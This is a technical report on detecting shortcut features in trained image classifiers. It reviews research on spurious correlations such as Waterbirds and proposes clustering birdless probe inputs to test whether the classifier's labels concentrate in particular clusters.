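# Finding Shortcut Features in a Trained Classifier by Clustering Unrelated Inputs and Testing the Labels It Gives Them

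## Shortcuts and why ordinary testing misses them

A classifier is a trained network that assigns every input one label from a fixed list. During training on labelled examples, it can come to depend on any pattern that helps predict the labels, including patterns unrelated to what the labels mean. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that recognised cows on grassland but failed on cows elsewhere. It also describes one that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital system, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and its predictions relied largely on the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

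Both failures showed up on data from outside the original collection. Often nobody has such data, or nobody knows what it should contain. A less direct method uses the fact that a classifier must label even inputs that show none of its classes. Researchers can give it such inputs, group them by the network's internal representations, and check whether some groups receive one label far more often than other groups do.

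### From an input to a label

A typical image classifier consists of a large feature extractor and a small final layer. The feature extractor is a stack of layers that turns an image's pixels into a vector of numbers called the latent embedding, or embedding for short. Every internal layer produces an embedding, but most work uses the one that enters the final layer. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, that embedding has 2,048 entries.

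The final linear layer turns the embedding into one score per label. For each label k it holds a list of weights w_k, one for every entry of the embedding z, and a constant b_k. The score is the weighted sum

s_k = w_k · z + b_k

and the classifier outputs the label with the highest score. Nothing in this arithmetic allows it to abstain. If the only labels are "waterbird" and "landbird", a photograph of a lorry gets two scores like any other photograph, one of them is higher, and the lorry becomes a bird.

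### The waterbird example

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study shortcuts under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", and pasted each bird onto a new scene of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

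| Training images | Number | Label from a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |

The group sizes in the table come from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). The paper's text assigns the sizes to the groups in reverse order. The table instead follows the original dataset, in which waterbirds on land are the smallest group.

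A feature here means any property of an input, such as a patch of colour or the presence of a beak. A core feature is part of what defines the class, such as the shape of a bird's bill or feet. A spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a label and a feature that is not part of what defines the label, such as the association between "waterbird" and water. If a trained classifier uses such a feature to make predictions, the feature is a shortcut. Whether a spurious correlation leads to a shortcut therefore depends on the network, and a dataset may contain many spurious correlations that a given network does not use.

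The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. The correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds is of the first kind, because waterbirds do spend more time on water. If one photographer had signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the signature would be of the second kind, and would predict the label only in that dataset.

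Training does little to stop the network from relying on the background. It adjusts the weights until the network outputs the right labels, without any information about which features should determine them, so a simple feature that works has an advantage over a complicated one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small case. The true label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it, but a simpler spurious feature also correlates with the label. In a two-layer network, the spurious feature competes with the true signal and eventually suppresses it. When the correlation is as strong as possible, the spurious feature always comes to dominate.

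Larger networks often learn both the shortcut and the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with all the mismatched images removed, so the background always matched the label. On test images, its accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had outweighed them. They also found that the scores for a whole picture were close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so at least on this dataset, water adds to the "waterbird" score whether or not there is a bird in front of it. Geirhos and colleagues give a less clear-cut example, in which a network may label a green hillside with no animal on it "herd of grazing sheep".

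It is less clear where in the network the fault lies. Kirichenko and colleagues placed it mainly in the weights of the final layer, because retraining that layer alone on balanced data largely repaired the classifier. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) instead found that the whole network contributes, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the core one. The findings are compatible, since retraining the final layer can compensate for damage in earlier layers, but they are a reason not to assume that the fault lies in a single layer.

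### Held-out accuracy and counterexamples

The ordinary way to test a classifier is to measure its accuracy on a random sample of the data held out of training. On held-out data with the same mix as the table, a classifier that used only the background would label about 95% of the images correctly. A classifier that used only the birds could easily get a similar score, because some birds are hard to tell apart. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so getting every one of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

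Measured results closely match this arithmetic. With standard training, the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues labelled every training image correctly and reached 97.3% accuracy on test data weighted to match the training mix, but only 60.0% in the worst group. After a single pass through the training data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is nearly what the pure background rule would give. Kirichenko and colleagues later trained the same kind of network under eight combinations of settings. Average accuracy stayed between 94.4% and 98.1%, so a developer who saw only the averages would have had little sign that accuracy in the worst group ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%.

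In these cases, the data contain at least some mismatched images. If there are none, held-out data from the same source cannot reveal a shortcut, because two rules that agree on everything the source produces will get the same score on any test set from it, however large. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would each separate the two classes. The network used position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the layout changed.

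To tell the rules apart, a test set needs counterexamples, which are inputs where the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels, such as a waterbird in a forest. Sagawa and colleagues split each class in their test set evenly between the two backgrounds, so a rule that used only the background would score 50%. They could do this because they composed the pictures themselves. For their other datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of sentence pairs, they had no way to produce more examples of the rare combinations.

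Researchers in other fields use the same method. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) concerns robots that follow language instructions. Each task was paired with an irrelevant visual cue in training. The test switches the pairings and measures how often the robot starts on the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, studied models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. They altered the test problems in a way that changes the numbers the model receives but cannot affect the algorithms. The model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. With a more robust set of inputs, R² stayed at 0.66, although the ordinary test had ranked that set last. Ordinary testing can therefore lead a developer to choose the model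 that depends on a shortcut.

All of these tests presuppose that someone already knows what to vary. The waterbird test set exists because its makers suspected the background.

### What counts as spurious

Whether the background is spurious depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the images alone. If the task were to identify the habitat in a photograph, the water would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to do this on the same images. The network then relied on the bird, and its accuracy was 91.2% on average but 77.4% in the worst group.

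Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how 287 papers justify calling a correlation "spurious". In statistics the word means non-causal, but only 4% of the papers relied on a causal definition. The others considered whether a correlation generalises to new data (44%), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one that a human would use (18%), and some papers combined several of these criteria. A correlation can be spurious by one criterion and not by another. For example, the correlation between grass and cows may well hold in most new photographs of cows, even though grass is not part of a cow.

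Any formal definition of a shortcut has to include this judgement. Geirhos and colleagues make it when they choose the test data. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on data from the training source and fails on data that differ systematically from it. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious correlation as the association of a label with an attribute that does not predict it, and measure the damage by the error on the worst combination of label and attribute. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this leaves out attributes that always accompany a label, as water would if no waterbird ever appeared on land. It instead starts from a list of features relevant to the task, calls any correlation between the label and an unlisted feature spurious, and says a model has a shortcut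 when it relies on such a correlation. This report uses a similar definition, which is simple but leaves the judgement entirely to whoever writes the list.

Tanaka and colleagues define a shortcut using conditional independence. They divide the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part supplies, but in deployment it adds none. This definition captures the idea that a shortcut stops helping in deployment, but it fits Waterbirds awkwardly. In that dataset, the species determines the label, so the background adds nothing once the species is known, even in training. The background adds information only if the core feature is defined as what a network manages to extract from a small or blurred bird.

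A definition in terms of behaviour comes from Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, who note that the field still has no unified one. They compare pairs of inputs. Take two pictures with the same type of bird on different backgrounds, and two with different types of bird on the same background. For each kind of pair, compute how often the classifier gives both pictures the same label, minus how often their true labels are the same. Call the result S_background for the pairs that differ in background and S_bird for the pairs that differ in bird. The background is a shortcut relative to the bird if S_background is smaller than S_bird, and the strength of the bias is

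(S_bird − S_background) / 2

A classifier that relies on the background gives different labels to the same type of bird, so S_background = 0 − 1 = −1. It also gives the same label to different types, so S_bird = 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A classifier that relies on the bird has a score of 0 for both and no bias.

This has the advantage of being computable, but only for features someone has already specified. It is also very permissive. Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to it. The classifier's own output, treated as a feature, satisfies the definition, so a shortcut in this sense need not be anything a person could recognise or remove.

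An experiment can show whether a classifier uses the background, but the people who set the task have to decide whether it should.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Much of the research on shortcuts starts with a feature that researchers already suspect. Bell and Wang observe that researchers typically look into spurious correlations only when a test set happens to capture the resulting failures. Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods for repairing classifiers use data labelled by group to choose their settings, even the methods that do not need such data for training. To label images by a feature such as background, someone must first have thought of that feature.

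With real data there may be no such person. People can barely see some of the patterns that networks exploit, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets do not remove shortcut opportunities. Finding shortcuts is even harder for someone who receives a finished classifier without its training data. They cannot count how often water accompanies "waterbird" or search the collection for exceptions, and they may have no labelled bird pictures at all.

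Such a person can still run the classifier on any image and record the label and, with access to the network's internals, the embedding. If a background can raise a score with no bird present, pictures without birds are worth testing. Suppose harbours, swimming pools and flooded fields have similar embeddings and the classifier labels nearly all of them "waterbird", while other birdless pictures are split between the two labels. That would be a reason to suspect that the classifier relies on water, even for someone who had never thought of it.

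## The test from start to finish

A search of research papers and forum posts found no work that proposes or evaluates this whole procedure, so the version below combines parts that researchers have used separately. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists more than two dozen methods for detecting shortcuts, and none clusters inputs from outside the classifier's classes.

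The nearest precedent is a short experiment by Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*. Dai trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and then gave it pictures from the other eight. The network labelled 93.1% of the ships and 91.9% of the planes "cat", and 72.5% of the horses "dog", although Dai had expected the pictures to spread randomly over the two labels. CIFAR-10's pictures were already sorted into classes, but unsorted photographs have to be grouped some other way.

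*Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) describes a method that clusters training images by how strongly the classifier's predictions depend on attributes detected in them. The method treats an uneven spread of same-class images over the resulting space as a sign of bias, which the paper illustrates with one cluster for water and one for land. Unlike the test described here, the method needs labelled training images.

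### The steps

A probe input is an input that someone feeds to a classifier to study it. Here, no probe input shows any of the classifier's classes.

1. Collect N probe inputs. For a bird classifier, these could be photographs of harbours, kitchens and streets with no birds in them.
2. Run the classifier on each input and record the label it outputs. The share of each label over the whole set is the baseline label distribution.
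3. Turn each input into an embedding. This can come from an internal layer of the classifier or from an independent encoder, which is a separate network not trained on the classifier's task.
4. Cluster the embeddings, that is, divide them into groups whose members lie close together. Do not use the labels from step 2.
5. Make a table with one row per cluster and one column per label. The entry n_ck is the number of inputs in cluster c that received label k.
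6. Test whether the rows differ from the baseline by more than chance would produce, and flag the clusters that depart from it most. The size of a cluster's departure is its label concentration.
7. Look at the inputs in each flagged cluster and work out what they have in common.

Step 4 has to ignore the labels. If it used them to form the clusters, the clusters would differ in their labels by construction, and step 6 would flag clusters even in a classifier with no shortcut. Clustering on the classifier's own embeddings brings back part of this problem, because the final layer computes the labels from them.

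A simpler design would skip the clustering, sort the inputs by label and inspect each group. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes feeding a million images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, then averaging the images that received each label. When given these averages, the network assigned each one its original label, except for the 8, which it labelled 2. On CIFAR-10 the averages did not resemble the classes, but using them as a classifier still gave 23.71% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper suggests that the CIFAR-10 images may be less well aligned than those in the other collections. Photographs of harbours and kitchens are not aligned at all, so averaging them pixel by pixel would produce a blur. An embedding can place two harbours close together even if the water is in a different part of each picture.

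A person has to do step 7. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews methods that cluster explanations of a classifier's predictions, such as heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most. One of these methods revealed that a classifier was using photographers' watermarks to detect horses. In the paper's own example, every image in an outlying cluster contained a band-aid, but the paper notes that a person must still decide whether such a cluster reflects valid or spurious behaviour. A person must also interpret a table of labels by cluster, because the table doesn't record what the images in each row show.

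### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone runs a classifier with the labels "landbird" and "waterbird" on 1,000 photographs without birds. It labels 600 of them "landbird" and 400 "waterbird". Clustering divides the photographs into five groups.

| Cluster | What the images show | Landbird | Waterbird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | water scenes | 30 | 170 | 200 |
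| B | forests | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| C | kitchens | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| D | streets | 204 | 96 | 300 |
| E | plain backgrounds | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| All | | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The clustering produces only the letters. A person looked at the images and wrote the descriptions in the second column. For a large table, that person might look only at the flagged rows.

Cluster A stands out because the classifier labels the great majority of the water scenes "waterbird", the less common label overall. In cluster B, it labels four forests "landbird" for every one it labels "waterbird". That ratio is less striking than it looks, because "landbird" also leads by roughly two to one in the kitchens, the streets and the plain backgrounds. A majority for one label therefore means little until someone compares it with the rest of the table.

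The table suggests that the classifier relies on water and perhaps also on trees. The images in cluster A probably share other features too, such as blue areas, a flat horizon or boats, and the table doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the water or on one of these. Finding out requires further experiments on the images.

### Why the background must explain the labels

The test works by elimination. If none of the photographs contains a bird, a bird cannot be the reason the classifier labels one "waterbird" and another "landbird". The difference must come from something else in the pictures. When similar pictures receive the same label, whatever they share is a candidate for the shortcut feature.

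Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, put this in a formula. They describe an image as

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

where z_inv stands for the core features, z_e for features of the surroundings, and τ for the process that turns both into pixels. A photograph of a boat on a lake has the surroundings of a waterbird but nothing of the bird.

To check what a classifier does with such images, they then trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, on versions of Waterbirds and gave it scenes of land and water from another collection of photographs. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird". The invented figures for clusters A and B are similar. This result is the best direct evidence for the reasoning behind the test, but it doesn't support the clustering step, because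 Ming and colleagues chose the two kinds of scene in advance.

Their second experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a network to tell grey hair from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The network then labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair". Ming and colleagues attribute this to the network's reliance on gender, since a bald man has no hair to judge. But a pale scalp might look more like grey hair than brown hair, so the network could be responding to something close to the core feature.

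Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found the same behaviour in classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Four networks labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" when there was no hummingbird in them, graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough on its own to trigger the label. To find these pictures, Neuhaus and colleagues ranked nine million photographs by how strongly they showed a suspected feature and kept ones that all four networks had labelled as the class in question. The pictures therefore show that harmful features exist, but not how often they trigger the label.

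Other researchers have applied the same process of elimination to datasets. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how they trained classifiers only on small pieces cut from the images in several benchmark collections, chosen so that a person could recognise nothing in them. Accuracy was above chance for every collection tested. Since the pieces did not visibly show the objects, the classifiers must have used some other difference between the classes, such as the conditions in which the pictures were taken.

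### What the reasoning assumes

The elimination works only if the core features are absent, which is impossible to arrange for some classifiers. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a forum post about text classifiers, describes one trained on Spanish code and English prose that learned to distinguish Spanish from English instead of code from prose. Testing it on passages that are neither code nor prose is impossible, because any passage without code counts as prose. To expose the shortcut, the experiment used Spanish prose and English code instead, which required knowing which two features to recombine.

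Even when the classes leave room for unrelated inputs, a person who checks a photograph for birds may miss features that a network responds to. Dai's cat-and-dog network may have labelled horses "dog" because horses and dogs have similar bodies, in which case it was responding to a core feature in an unexpected place. Similarly, a boat with a curved white prow might look enough like a swan to be labelled "waterbird" even if the network ignored the water. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* reports a more extreme case, in which networks trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions when 95% of the image was missing and the rest made no sense to people.

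The test uses only pictures without birds, but people who use the classifier care about how it labels pictures with birds. The test therefore relies on a second assumption, that the classifier's response to a background carries over to pictures with a bird in them. The inference is straightforward if the bird and the background contribute separately to the score, as Kirichenko and colleagues found on Waterbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues' study of feeders offers some support, since the networks labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird". "Bee" is an ImageNet class, so the feeder outweighed an object that the networks had learned to recognise.

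But a network could also combine features in ways that break the connection. It might use water only to settle doubtful cases, after other features have indicated a bird, and the test would then miss a shortcut that affects real predictions. Or it might respond to water when the input has no other useful features but ignore it whenever a bird is clearly visible, and the test would then flag a shortcut that rarely causes errors in use.

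The label must also depend on something in the cluster's inputs. It may instead be a default class, the label a classifier tends to give when an input activates few of its features. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports a possible case. A classifier of surgical instruments received images from a different surgical dataset, and most of them landed near the class "grasper" in its embedding space. When it labelled these images "grasper", its average confidence was 94.04%, compared with 79.07% on images from its own dataset. The paper suggests that the classifier favours this label for instruments that do not clearly belong to any other class. In the test, such images could form a cluster with an extreme label share without any spurious feature.

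The cause of a default can be hard to establish. When Dai trained a network on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, it labelled nearly every image of random noise "bird". Dai ruled out a simple explanation based on the scoring formula, which was that noise activates none of the network's features, so the weighted sum w_k · z is close to zero for every label and the label with the largest constant b_k wins. "Bird" did not have the largest constant, and the weighted sums were not small. Networks with different starting weights and different designs also labelled the noise "bird", so Dai looked for the cause in the dataset. Birds in the training pictures may tend to appear against noise-like backgrounds, which would make this default a shortcut after all, but Dai did not verify this.

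Finally, the suspected feature has to occur in the probe inputs, and the embedding has to group the inputs that share it. Without water scenes there would be no cluster A. If the water scenes were scattered over all five clusters, every row would include some of them and none would stand out. A table with similar rows can therefore mean that the classifier has no strong shortcut, or that the probe inputs or the clustering could not have revealed one.

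### What access the test needs

Access to a network is white-box when researchers can see everything inside it, grey-box when they can see some of it, and black-box when they can see only what it returns. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) assumes a strict form of black-box access, in which a company offers a classifier over the internet and users see only the probability it assigns to each label, not its architecture, weights or training data.

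With an independent encoder, the test needs even less from the classifier, which only has to return one label per input. The tester can compute the embeddings, clusters and table on their own computer. The main practical requirement is that the classifier accept N inputs. Others have used embeddings from a separate encoder to examine a classifier before. *FACTS First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice to Discover Bias* (Yenamandra, 2023) mentions an earlier tool called Domino, which looks for a model's systematic errors by clustering cross-modal embeddings, which represent images and text in the same space.

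Probabilities, if available, can reveal a shortcut that labels miss. Suppose water raises the probability of "waterbird" from 10% to 45%. The classifier still outputs "landbird", so a table of labels would not show this effect, but the average probability of "waterbird" would be higher in the water cluster than elsewhere.

Using the classifier's own embeddings requires more access, because the tester must read the values at an internal layer. That usually means having the network's files or the cooperation of whoever runs it. This version of the test is therefore not strictly black-box, even though it uses no training data and changes no weights. In return, the tester can group inputs by the features the classifier represents, which an independent encoder might not separate.

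Someone with full access to the classifier can look for shortcuts without probe inputs. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents a method that collects concepts from a dataset, discards those related to any class, and searches the classifier's learned weights for links between the remaining "class-neutral" concepts and the labels. The idea is similar to that of the clustering test, since a concept unrelated to every class should not favour any of them. But this method needs the weights and a list of named concepts, whereas the clustering test can flag a group of images before anyone has named what they share.

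## Choosing the probe inputs

Probe inputs must not show the classes or their core features, but the set as a whole must contain the shortcut in varying amounts. These requirements conflict because inputs that more closely resemble the training data are more likely to contain both the shortcut and the classes. For a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, holiday photographs would show neither lungs nor the metal token that identified a hospital, while more chest X-rays from the same hospitals would show both.

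A simple model shows why both demands matter. Ming and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with two classes, trained on data where both the core features and the background help predict the label. For an input that shows neither class, its score in favour of class 1 can be written as

score = c + 2βs + log(η / (1 − η))

and it outputs class 1 when the score is above zero. Here s is the amount of the spurious feature in the input, β is how strongly the classifier relies on that feature, and η is the share of class 1 in the training data. The term c is whatever the input adds through the core features. Ming and colleagues assume that the unrelated object has nothing in common with those features, so c is zero.

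The first requirement keeps c at zero, so that a label caused by a bird-like shape, such as a swan-shaped boat, is not mistaken for evidence that the classifier relies on water. The second makes s vary, because if s were the same for every input, every input would get the same score and label, however large β is. In the Waterbirds training set, 1,113 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds, so the last term is about −1.2. A classifier with no shortcut (β = 0) would label every birdless picture "landbird", while one that relied on water would switch to "waterbird" wherever 2βs exceeded 1.2. A real network also responds to many minor features of kitchens and streets, so its labels would vary somewhat even without a shortcut.

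The first requirement applies differently when one of the labels means that something is absent. "No pneumonia" is arguably the right label for a holiday photograph, so a cluster of such photographs is not suspicious if the classifier labels them all "no pneumonia", but it is if the classifier labels them all "pneumonia".

### Random noise

Random noise is the easiest kind of probe to produce and the least likely to depict one of the classes, because every pixel takes a random value. Borji and Lin, in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, took their method from human vision research, in which experimenters hide one of two patterns in noise, ask people which one they see, and average the noise separately for each answer. For a classifier with two labels, the classification image is the average of the noise images it labelled 2 minus the average of those it labelled 1.

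Averaging works because most of the noise cancels out. A pixel that pushes the classifier towards label 2 is slightly brighter, on average, in the images that received that label, while a pixel that has no effect on the label is equally bright, on average, in those images and the rest. The random variation left in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with 1,000 images it is about 3% of the variation in a single image. In the experiment on handwritten digits, recognisable shapes started to appear after 10,000 noise images, spread over ten labels.

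A classification image could in principle expose a shortcut that always occupies the same pixels, such as a watermark in one corner. It is much less likely to expose a reliance on water, which can appear anywhere in a picture and has textures that independent random pixels practically never form. A person may also fail to see what an average contains. Borji and Lin tried the method on logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, and got averages that did not look like digits. When they labelled each test digit by the average it matched best, accuracy was 47.6%. The averages from the neural network looked much more like digits but gave only 25.8% accuracy.

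Noise with some structure can be more efficient. Borji and Lin described the training images as combinations of 960 small striped patches, found the 250 directions in which these combinations varied most, and generated new images by choosing random values along those directions. With this noise, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5% on the digits but fell slightly on CIFAR-10. With noise from a lightly trained autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, they needed only about 100 inputs. However, they trained it just enough for its output to contain faint traces of digits, so these more efficient inputs were no longer unrelated to the classes.

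Classifiers often assign noise to a few default classes, which makes it useless for studying the other labels. Borji and Lin gave a million structured noise images to several networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. GoogLeNet gave every image the same label. ResNet-101 spread its labels most widely but still left 539 unused. This may be partly because the images were much smaller than those the networks had trained on.

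Pure noise is also a poor fit for clustering, because independent noise images all lie at about the same distance from one another and so form no natural groups. Averaging them by label makes more sense.

### Pieces of background

Background cropped from the kind of image the classifier was trained on comes closer to meeting both demands. It is from the same camera, scanner or hospital as the training data, but with luck it contains no part of the object.

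*Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* describes earlier experiments by Dhar and Shamir. They cut a seemingly blank 20 × 20 pixel piece from each picture in Yale Faces B, a collection of face photographs, and trained a network to name the person from that piece alone. The network named the correct person about 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.57% for guessing. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

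These networks were trained on the pieces, so the results show only that the collections contain a spurious correlation that a network could learn. A classifier trained on whole pictures may not use it. To find out whether it does, the tester has to leave the classifier as it is and change only the input.

Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* with eight collections of plant photographs, for tasks such as telling crops from weeds. They trained four kinds of network on whole pictures. They then cut five pieces of 20 × 20 pixels from each test picture, one at each corner and one in the centre, and enlarged them to the network's input size. The networks did better than chance on the pieces from six of the eight collections, and much better on four.

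Part of this advantage came from unequal class sizes. Suppose 80% of the pictures in a collection show weeds. A network that labels every piece "weed" is right 80% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, even though it has learned nothing from the background. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the four collections with equal numbers of pictures per class. The advantage persisted in some cases, but class sizes accounted for a large part of it in others. The clustering test avoids this error because it compares clusters with one another. If the classifier labels every piece "weed", all the rows of the table look the same. The test also doesn't need the true label of the picture each piece came from.

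Small pieces also have drawbacks. Enlarging one from 20 to 224 pixels a side magnifies everything in it elevenfold, so a texture that the network learned at one scale appears at another. A small piece can contain soil or a patch of sky but not a shoreline. It may also still contain the object. Dalal and colleagues call their pieces "background-dominated" because some, especially the central ones, may show part of a plant.

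Covering the object keeps more of the scene. For photographs with the object in the middle, Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest using the outer border of the picture to stand in for the background. However, Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask that follows the object's outline still shows its shape, while a rectangular mask can hide much of the picture. The outline alone may be enough for a network to recognise a bird, for example.

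Some images have no irrelevant part to cut out. For these, *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* proposes training and testing networks on filtered versions of the whole images. If accuracy stays the same or rises after filtering, the labels may depend on traces of how the images were made. This again tests the collection rather than a finished classifier. The filtered images also cannot serve as probe inputs because they still contain the classes.

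### Pictures of other things

Ordinary photographs can contain complex features that noise and small pieces lack, such as shorelines, hands, fences or printed text. They also form natural groups, which the clustering step needs. But some photographs are more informative about a given classifier than others.

Zhang and Ranganath call a property that is irrelevant to the task, such as the background, a "nuisance". They distinguish unrelated inputs whose nuisance values occurred in training from those whose values did not. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a boat on a lake belongs to the first group and an indoor scene to the second. If the classifier has learned to respond to the background, it responds to the boat much as it does to a waterbird. Its response to the indoor scene is harder to predict because no such background appeared in training. In their experiments on three datasets,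 methods that recognise unrelated inputs from a classifier's outputs or embeddings generally did worse when those inputs shared nuisance values with the training data.

In the clustering test, indoor scenes therefore mostly contribute to the baseline, while lakes and forests provide the evidence about the background. A tester who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose inputs for it directly, but can often keep an image's setting and change its subject. Zhang and Ranganath note that when a system is in use, unusual inputs tend to come from the same settings as ordinary ones. For example, a factory's camera photographs defective products on the same floor as good ones.

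For the pneumonia classifier, X-rays of hands and knees from the same hospitals might carry the same metal tokens without showing any lungs. These X-rays would have to come from several hospitals, or the token would not vary. Dalal and colleagues mention wildlife classifiers that did badly at new camera locations because they had learned to predict the species from the background. Empty frames from the original cameras would show those backgrounds without the animals.

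Such material isn't always available, and a general collection of photographs may not contain the right feature. When Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for hummingbird feeders, many of the results showed red flowers instead, because the collection contained few feeders. If it had contained 1,000 photographs of feeders, a random sample of 10,000 would include about one, too few to form a cluster.

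### Pictures that show a suspected feature

A tester who already suspects a feature can collect pictures that contain that feature but not the class. Two sets of experiments did this, and they provide most of the evidence that a shortcut can determine the label of an unrelated picture.

Ming and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut by building versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training images. At 50%, the background does not predict the label. The shares given in the previous section (93.9% of water scenes labelled "waterbird" and 80.7% of land scenes labelled "landbird") come from networks trained on such data.

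The paper does not specify which version produced those shares, and it gives none for the version in which the background is uninformative, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the correlation in the training data. The contrast between the two kinds of scene still suggests that the background affected the label. If the networks had tended to label any picture without a bird "waterbird", they would have given that label to most of the land scenes too, but they gave it to only 19.3% of them.

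The experiment with bald men had no such contrast in the suspected feature, gender, because all the probe pictures showed men. Pictures of bald women would have helped show whether the networks labelled the men "grey hair" because of their gender or their bald heads.

Ming and colleagues also tested whether the networks' confidence could distinguish the unrelated pictures from the bird pictures. They computed a confidence score for each picture and set a threshold that 95% of the bird pictures passed. The table shows the share of birdless pictures that also passed, averaged over four training runs.

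| Birdless pictures | Background matches bird in 50% | In 70% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN collection) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN collection) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN collection) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The land and water scenes passed most often in every version, which fits the idea that a familiar background makes the network treat a picture as a bird picture. But well over half of them passed even when the background was useless for predicting the label, so a confident prediction on its own is not evidence of a shortcut. The increase from 59.9% to 74.2% is also not much larger than the typical variation between runs of 12 to 13 percentage points.

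The trend is clearer in a third dataset, where the networks learned to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1 on coloured backgrounds. The probe pictures showed other digits on the same colours. As colour and digit became more strongly linked in the training data, the share of probe pictures that passed rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and then to 30.5%.

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the comparison and found the same trends but different numbers, partly because their Waterbirds results changed with the random seed used to compose the dataset. A figure such as 93.9% therefore describes particular networks and a particular version of the data, and other classifiers with the same shortcut may give quite different shares.

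Neuhaus and colleagues looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted, in classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. To find candidates, they took the training images of each ImageNet class and identified the main directions in which the images' contributions to the class's score varied. For "hummingbird", one of these directions corresponded to bird feeders. A person inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, using the training images that showed each direction most strongly and a synthetic image that exaggerated it. This took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

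The Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 photographs for each of 100 of these features. Each photograph shows the feature but not the class, and two people had to agree that the class was absent. Anyone can use the dataset to test an ImageNet classifier on pictures such as feeders without hummingbirds or flags without flagpoles.

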